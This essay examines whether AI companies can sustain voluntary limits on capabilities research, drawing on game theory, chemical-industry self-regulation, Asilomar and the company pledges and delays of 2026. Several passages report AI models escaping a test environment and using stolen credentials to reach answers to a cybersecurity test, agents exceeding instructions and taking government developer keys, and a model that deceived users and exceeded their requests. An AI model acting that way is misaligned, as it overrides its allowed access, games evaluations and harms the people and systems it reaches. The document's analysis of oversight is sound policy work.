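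New York has gone furthest. In mid-2026 Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use. According to her order, the pause would keep New Yorkers from paying for lines and other equipment built for demand that might never fully arrive. Companies can still build in other states, whereas the WPB's limitation orders covered a whole industry nationwide. The federal government, by contrast, invoked emergency powers in April to speed up work on the grid.

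In June 2026 the governor of the Bank of England said that electricity for AI might have to be rationed. The American measures are not rationing in the wartime sense, because a company that pays the cost of its supply can still have as much electricity as suppliers can deliver.

### What a company would cut first

Even rationing would not necessarily slow capabilities research. Suppose a company has 200 megawatts, uses 80 of them for research and plans to add 100 next year, with 40 for research and 60 for customers. If a moratorium stops the new data centre, the company can still raise research to 120 megawatts, as planned, by cutting customers and other work from 120 to 80. This would lose it revenue, so if customers brought in enough money, it would probably share the shortfall between research and other uses. Competition with other AI developers would give it a reason to protect research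 instead.

A company can protect only so much from a power cut. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company without a compute cap, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute, and everything else, including idle chips, takes 36. A 10 per cent cut in power could come entirely out of the 19 per cent that serves customers, although it would about halve their service. A cut of more than about a third would have to reach capabilities research. By then the company might have given up its safety research and misuse monitoring, which together use 8 per cent.

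Companies can also avoid limits on grid electricity by generating their own. A third of planned data centres would generate power on site, mostly from gas, according to the research firm Cleanview, cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. This helps households where the grid is short of capacity, but a limit on grid electricity alone would not cover the computing at those sites.

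A government that rationed electricity to slow AI would therefore also have to decide which work a company must cut first. The brownout order made such a choice when it banned lit shop signs and left factories alone. Inspectors could check the signs from the street, but finding out which chips were doing capabilities research would require the companies' computing logs.

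## Why rivals break voluntary agreements

AI companies could agree among themselves to limit capabilities research, and let auditors read their computing logs, without waiting for a law. How long the agreement lasted would depend on what each company could gain by breaking it and how soon the others found out. Game theorists, who study such interdependent choices mathematically, usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in July 2026, after more than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition for an international way to slow development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

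### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose two companies have agreed to hold back. Each quarter, each company can keep the agreement or secretly race. If both keep it, each earns R for the quarter. If both race, each earns P, which is less than R. If only one races, it earns T, which is more than R, and the other earns less than P. If the agreement lasted only one quarter, both would race.

The hope of future cooperation can change this. Suppose it takes L quarters to detect cheating, after which both companies race for good. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next quarter compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9 a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents now. A company that always keeps the agreement earns

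R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A company that cheats earns T for L quarters and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 − d).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L, and this rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is what a cheat gains at first divided by what it loses when its partner finds out. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it equals 0.5. With d = 0.9, six quarters give 0.9^6 = 0.53 and seven give 0.48, so the agreement holds if detection takes no more than six quarters. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating that stays hidden for six quarters and 30.9 for cheating that stays hidden for seven.

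The calculation assumes that the race never ends. Many people in the industry expect one company eventually to pull too far ahead for the others to catch up. If there is a 10 per cent chance each quarter that this happens, the weight of the next quarter falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the race may be over by then. Since 0.81³ is 0.53 and 0.81⁴ is 0.43, the agreement now holds only if cheating is detected within three quarters.

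Patient investors would not solve this problem. A company that discounted the future by an ordinary 10 per cent a year would have a quarterly d of about 0.976, and could be trusted even if detection took seven years. With the same 10 per cent chance each quarter that the race ends, it could be trusted only if detection took no more than five quarters.

### What the simple model leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and small changes to them greatly affect the results. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the first example at a time, with d kept at 0.9.

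| Change to the example | New value | Longest delay in detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 6 quarters |
| A trailing company gains less from the agreement | R = 2 | 2 quarters |
| A cheat keeps part of its lead after it is caught | P = 2 for the cheat | 3 quarters |
| Cheating costs the company staff or customers | T = 4 | 10 quarters |
| The partner races for only a year, then restores the agreement | Payoffs unchanged | 2 quarters |

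A limit that preserves companies' relative positions suits the leader better than the companies behind it, which have more reason to cheat. The leader may not need an agreement to slow down a little, because it can use its lead for safety work until its rivals catch up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead".

Cheating can also increase the prize. Research accumulates, and a better model can help to build the next one, so a company that has cheated for a year keeps some of its lead when its rivals resume racing. Cheating may also make a company more likely to win the race. The example leaves this out because its 10 per cent chance is the same for honest and dishonest companies.

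Agreements become harder to keep as more companies join, because every one of them must resist the temptation to cheat. If each of five companies independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word for a year, the chance that all five do is about 77 per cent. Cheating is also harder to punish. When one company cheats, each of the other four can respond only by racing, which also hurts the three others that kept their word. They may therefore hesitate, and a company that expects this has less to fear from cheating.

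Reputation discourages companies from breaking agreements. Researchers who joined a company because of its safety promises may leave or talk to the press if it breaks them, and customers may wonder which other promises it will break. This reduces the gain from cheating and probably speeds up detection.

Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt about whether the prisoner's dilemma fits. If the danger is human extinction, a player may not want to race when the other holds back. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes alone to build superintelligent AI, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a world led by its rival at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 ×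 0.75 = 0.675. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so rushing is better. Each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because nobody in a stag hunt wants to break an agreement that the others are keeping. But this depends on what the players believe and want. With these risks, a country that valued the shared world at less than about 0.56 would rush even if its rival held back. Carlsmith also accepts that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary would race regardless and would not want an agreement.

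### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with no agreement, in which teams go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

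A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so se/µ = 1/n. The safety level is therefore µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

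Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. When µ = 1.5, the largest possible gap in capability counts one and a half times as much as dropping every precaution, and their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
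|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Disaster is generally more likely with more teams or more enmity between them. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambles is then unlikely to win.

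Companies that agree to a voluntary limit must be able to find out who is cheating, but they can do this without learning how good their rivals' models are. An auditor could report only whether each company had complied. The public would then not get the detailed figures that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

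The model covers a single race with no time to punish anyone, so it cannot show whether an agreement would last. It is more useful for describing what companies return to when an agreement fails. The worse that outcome looks to them, the lower P is and the stronger their reason to keep the agreement.

### The chemical industry's promise

The American chemical industry made one of the best-studied attempts at voluntary restraint. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident hurt the whole industry's reputation. The share of people who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible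 Care and required all its members to join.

The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices and required companies to work on reducing pollution, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

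King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members polluted more than similar non-members and improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half overall, but after 1989 non-members began cutting faster while members kept to their old pace.

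King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had made things worse. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The finding that the programme did not help is more secure.

Companies had chosen whether to join, so members might have differed from non-members in ways that the emissions reports did not show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting each plant's membership partly from the circumstances of its owner's other plants. Pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join, but it should not directly change pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and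 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per worker. In some versions of the test, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker was 7 to 9 per cent higher, which cancelled about a year of the industry's normal progress.

From 2005 members also had to pass an outside inspection. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. An inspector can only check a company against the standard it has accepted, and if that standard sets no limit on pollution, a plant that pollutes heavily can pass easily. A pledge by AI companies to use compute responsibly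 would have the same defect, however good the auditors were.

The nuclear power industry did better, according to Joseph Rees, a scholar whom King and Lenox cite. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition among them. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors may punish one another. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also lists impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

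### Users who govern themselves

Other groups have restrained themselves without a state to compel them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems whose users could each gain by taking too much. In the arrangements that lasted, people usually knew who had a right to use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, users contributed roughly in proportion to what they gained, and most could help to change the rules. Monitors who were users themselves, or who answered to them, watched the resource and its users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had a quick, inexpensive way to settle disputes, and the government respected their right to make rules. Where the resource was part of a larger system, people managed it at several levels.

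Ostrom and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as the group used it more. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the shared resource, but standard theory predicted that it would put in 64. Groups that could not talk put in more than 64. Groups that could discuss the problem face to face usually agreed on a lower total and mostly kept their promises, though nobody could enforce them. Groups that chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum after paying the fines.

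In a similar experiment in Colombia, some villagers could talk while others faced an outside rule with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule did worse. This is a good argument for letting AI companies help design a limit, and it suggests that a poorly enforced law could achieve less than an agreement the companies believed in.

But AI companies face different incentives from fishermen who share a lake. A fisherman who takes too many fish does not come to own the lake, whereas a company that cheats on a compute limit might win the whole market. AI also lacks a clear boundary between users and outsiders, because start-ups can enter the race and Chinese companies are already in it. Small penalties for first violations suit people who make mistakes over many seasons better than companies that expect one of them to win within a few years.

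### The laboratories that stopped

Competing biologists did stop promising work in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment. By 1973 new methods could combine the DNA of any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories to halt certain experiments until a conference could judge the risks.

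About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume research under strict safety rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that laboratories "universally observed" the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. Berg had led the effort, but Grace (2015) reached the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of its lessons for AI safety.

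The laboratories had plenty of reason to cheat. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes the young biologists entering the field as highly competitive. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months and delayed only three types of experiment. Scientists earned credit by publishing, and a paper based on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author, so secret work was worth little. This is probably the greatest difference from AI, where a company can profit from a method without describing it.

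Most laboratories also depended on the same funder. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, was the main funder of this work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and it supported some European laboratories too. A laboratory that broke the moratorium risked annoying the colleagues and officials who would decide on its next grant. The NIH later made safety rules based on the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants.

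Fear of legislation also helped. Berg says the participants wanted the science to move forward without leaving the rules to others. According to Quartz, one scientist at Asilomar warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and government interference. Congress passed no restrictive law, and Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety grew, until most recombinant DNA experiments needed no regulation.

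In theory, an agreement with a known end date should unravel. In the last month, nobody risks losing future cooperation by cheating, so everyone cheats. That removes the reason to comply in the month before, and so on back to the start. The biologists kept their agreement anyway, so conscience and reputation must have had some influence. But Berg observed that participants saw the risks in other people's experiments and not in their own, and AI companies could easily make the same mistake. He also thought the Asilomar approach would fail on newer controversies because economic self-interest and conflicting values often complicate them.

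### What a voluntary limit would need

The limit would have to be a number an outsider can check, such as chip-hours spent on capabilities research. The chemical companies eventually had outside inspectors, but their codes gave each company wide freedom to decide what counted as progress.

Checks would have to begin at once and come often. Reports every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, would leave a cheat little time to build a lead. The 18-month wait for independent checks under California's SB 27 is six quarters, the longest delay the first example allows and twice the delay it allows if the race might end. A law can make up for slow detection with heavy penalties, but a voluntary agreement has few to impose.

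An agreement would have to include every AI company close enough to overtake the others, and the trailing ones would need a reason to join. Car makers accepted equal percentage cuts in the spring of 1941, when the cuts were small. A deeper limit might have to give smaller AI companies a larger allowance, and the leaders would have to accept a narrower lead.

The penalty for cheating would also have to fall only on the cheat. If the only punishment is that everyone races again, the honest companies suffer too and may prefer to ignore the cheating. The biologists had a common funder and the nuclear companies had a regulator. AI companies would need something similar, perhaps cloud providers that refused to run the cheat's training jobs, and assurance that antitrust law allowed them to arrange it. Penalties that started small would make it safer to report an honest mistake.

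Finally, the agreement would have to start while the companies still expected the race to last. In the first example, if the chance of the race ending in the next quarter rose to 45 per cent, the weight on the future would fall to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. A company would then gain by cheating even if the others discovered it after a single quarter.

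## What AI companies have held back voluntarily

By December 2026 the leading AI companies had not agreed on any limit to capabilities research that an outsider could check. They had issued many statements in favour of slower development, made some promises about their own conduct, and delayed or withheld a model on a few occasions. The delays are the best evidence of whether voluntary restraint can survive race pressure, because a company that delays a model gives something up immediately. A statement requires almost no sacrifice, and a promise requires one only when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

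### Safety policies with an exit clause

Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on dangerous models. A typical policy names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have before it releases a model with any of them. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, also has a higher "critical" level, at which the company must pause development until it can build better controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

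AI companies can rewrite their own policies, and they have done so with rivals in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more cautious than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar footnote, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a danger that a careless rival had already created. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It separated the precautions it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

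These clauses resemble a strategy of cooperating as long as others do, which can hold an agreement together. But they let one careless company lower everyone's standard. Suppose three companies each test a new model for 20 weeks before release, and each allows itself to cut its testing to one week more than a faster rival's. If one company cuts its testing to five weeks, the other two may cut theirs to six, and nothing in their policies brings the figure back up. Still, a company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure is more honest, and informs the public better, if it says so beforehand.

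In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level. OpenAI did not confirm this, though it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and halted development for a time. The company judges for itself whether a model has reached that level, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its pledge.

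### Statements in July and September

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition for a way to slow AI development, appeared on 28 July, soon after the Hugging Face breach. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

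Signing therefore did not require the companies to give up anything. It may still have been useful, because in a stag hunt each player holds back only if it expects the others to do the same. Senior people at four rival companies had now publicly stated the same fear.

The companies went a little further in August, when they agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government could review frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the White House meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the text, so the public could not find out which models the framework covered or whether a company had complied.

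The heads of the companies spoke on Saturday 12 September. At ten in the morning, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that AI companies had to slow the pace at which they made their models more capable. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

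The essay also explains how a company would use extra time. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

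Support came quickly, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at seven in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

None of these endorsements included a date, an amount or a way for outsiders to measure the slowdown. The costliest announcement of the day came from Altman, who said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But OpenAI could still raise money privately, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

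Amodei made a more specific promise, committing Anthropic to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for a law or for its rivals. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch how Anthropic trained its models as well as test the finished ones. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

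### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

Two weeks later, on 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites during the summer. One had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Hours later the company said it had paused training its latest models, and it promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

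This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and both followed embarrassing incidents. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again. It set no end date and did not say how much of its compute the pause affected, so outsiders could not estimate the cost or the delay. No other company announced a halt in response.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Withholding a nearly finished product is a stronger form of restraint than pausing an experiment, because the company had already paid for the training and gave up the sales.

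*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the commercial damage to OpenAI, which cancelled the model a day before its annual event for software developers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Losses like these are expected when companies are racing each other. Jackson also points out that the public had to take OpenAI's word for what its tests had found. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it kept most of what the training had produced.

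The decision was also partly in OpenAI's interest. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a company that released one would risk lawsuits and another scandal. Shelving the model shows that a company will withhold a product it considers defective. It is weaker evidence of whether a company would withhold a model that worked well but was dangerously capable. OpenAI kept selling the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

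Rivals did not withhold models of their own in response. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The cancellation had cost the company a month or two of sales.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump prefers for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

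- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

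The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows for later laws or regulations but created no new legal requirement. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". He thought AI companies should police themselves. A few days earlier he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The accord has a broader membership than most earlier promises because it covers nearly all the leading American companies, so none of them could complain that it alone had to pay for auditors. But the commitments concern the quality of a company's controls and do not limit how fast it develops AI. A company could double its research compute between audits and still pass. The chemical industry's outside inspections had the same limitation, and they had no discernible effect on emissions.

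Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced a new personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began entering outside systems.

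### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

The largest package of voluntary restraint came from Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also wanted to improve alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend.

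In recent months Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending further testing.

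Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic therefore risked perhaps half of a three-month lead. The delay is short compared with what the proposed compute caps would cause, since holding capabilities research to 15 per cent of a fast-growing company's compute would set it back by a little over a year. Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

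The financial cost was probably modest. From July to September, Anthropic spent about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure. At that rate, leaving a tenth of the capacity idle for six weeks would have cost about $460 million. This is probably too high, since the chips could serve customers or refine existing models in the meantime. The cost of the staff transfers is harder to estimate, because the employees' value to the company lies in the research they would otherwise have done. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, gives a figure of $400,000 a year for Anthropic's entry-level job advertisements. At that salary, 100 people would earn $40 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in half a day.

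Outsiders could do little to verify the delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its compute on the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fraud on that scale. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because Amodei had made the promise publicly, hundreds of people must have known the training schedule, and several researchers had already left the company over safety. The evaluators Anthropic had admitted could also check. But a whistleblower could expose an outright lie more easily than a delay that merely fitted the company's plans.

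### What a waiting period does

Anthropic's most novel measure was a rule about using AI to improve AI. After the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for any significantly more powerful model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

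Simple arithmetic shows how much a wait slows research. Suppose a new model would let the company do its research g times as fast as before. During a wait of w days, the company works at the old speed and completes w days' worth of old-speed work. With the new model it could have done that work in w/g days, so the wait costs it

w − w/g = w(1 − 1/g) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
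|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The company loses this time once for each generation of models. Anthropic's 14 days would set it back about a week per generation if the new model doubled its research speed. The rule slows the company more when AI contributes more to research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is most needed. It also gives the company time to look for faults in a model before the model works on its successor. But 14 days is a weak limit, and Amodei describes it as a small first step.

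A waiting period is also fairly easy to audit from inside the company. Evaluators need to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model for capabilities work, and the company's computing logs would normally record both. Evaluators do not have to spend the rest of the year judging whether each project counts as capabilities research. The weak point is the starting date, because a company could use an unfinished version of the model for research and postpone the official end of training.

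OpenAI replied on the same day without matching any of these measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. They would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman added on social media that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

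That is too harsh on the second idea, which would stop a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards. But the essay proposed rules for the future, whereas Anthropic had changed its own schedule. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had already paused training in September, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The two delays came two months apart, and neither company made its delay conditional on the other's.

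### New models and the stock market

The companies kept releasing models while they were calling for restraint. The table lists the announced delays beside the main releases. The Anthropic dates come from Rojas, and the November date for Google's Gemini 4 Neon comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which counted the model as Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks.

| Month in 2026 | Delayed or withheld | Released |
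|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| November | Anthropic puts off pretraining its next model | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |

The releases do not prove that the calls for restraint were insincere, because a model released in November had been in preparation for months, and restraint in training should reduce releases only later. The table does show that none of the three companies stopped selling new models to slow down, and Anthropic's delay did not affect its existing products. Government restrictions had been much more disruptive that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release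 of GPT-5.6.

Outside measurement supports this. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported both the estimate and the delay. Amodei had called for a slower pace two months earlier, but the promises had not yet reduced the speed METR measured. The delay began only in November, so it could hardly have affected the estimate.

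Anthropic's share price rose after its announcement on 30 November, although investors had been expected to make restraint harder. The company had sold $81 billion of shares on 19 November. Its prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The announcement should have hurt the price if shareholders wanted speed above all, but the shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening and closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45.

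One day's trading is poor evidence of what investors want. Rumours the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption may have moved the price more than the delay did. Shareholders may also have thought six weeks too short to matter, or welcomed a lower risk of scandal. The rise does show that a listed company can announce a modest delay without an immediate fall in its share price, but shareholders might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one during which a rival released a clearly better model. Jackson saw signs in September that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems.

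### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread through what he calls a "race to the top." A company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still succeed, and then pressure from employees, customers and the press pushes its competitors to copy it. He says the term does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. In his main example, recruitment, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He believes that such effects are strong and that people underestimate them because they happen out of sight.

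Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman promised the same within days. By the end of the month, six companies had agreed in the accord to have outside auditors or evaluators. The idea clearly spread, though the accord may have owed more to the Hugging Face breach and the White House than to Anthropic's example.

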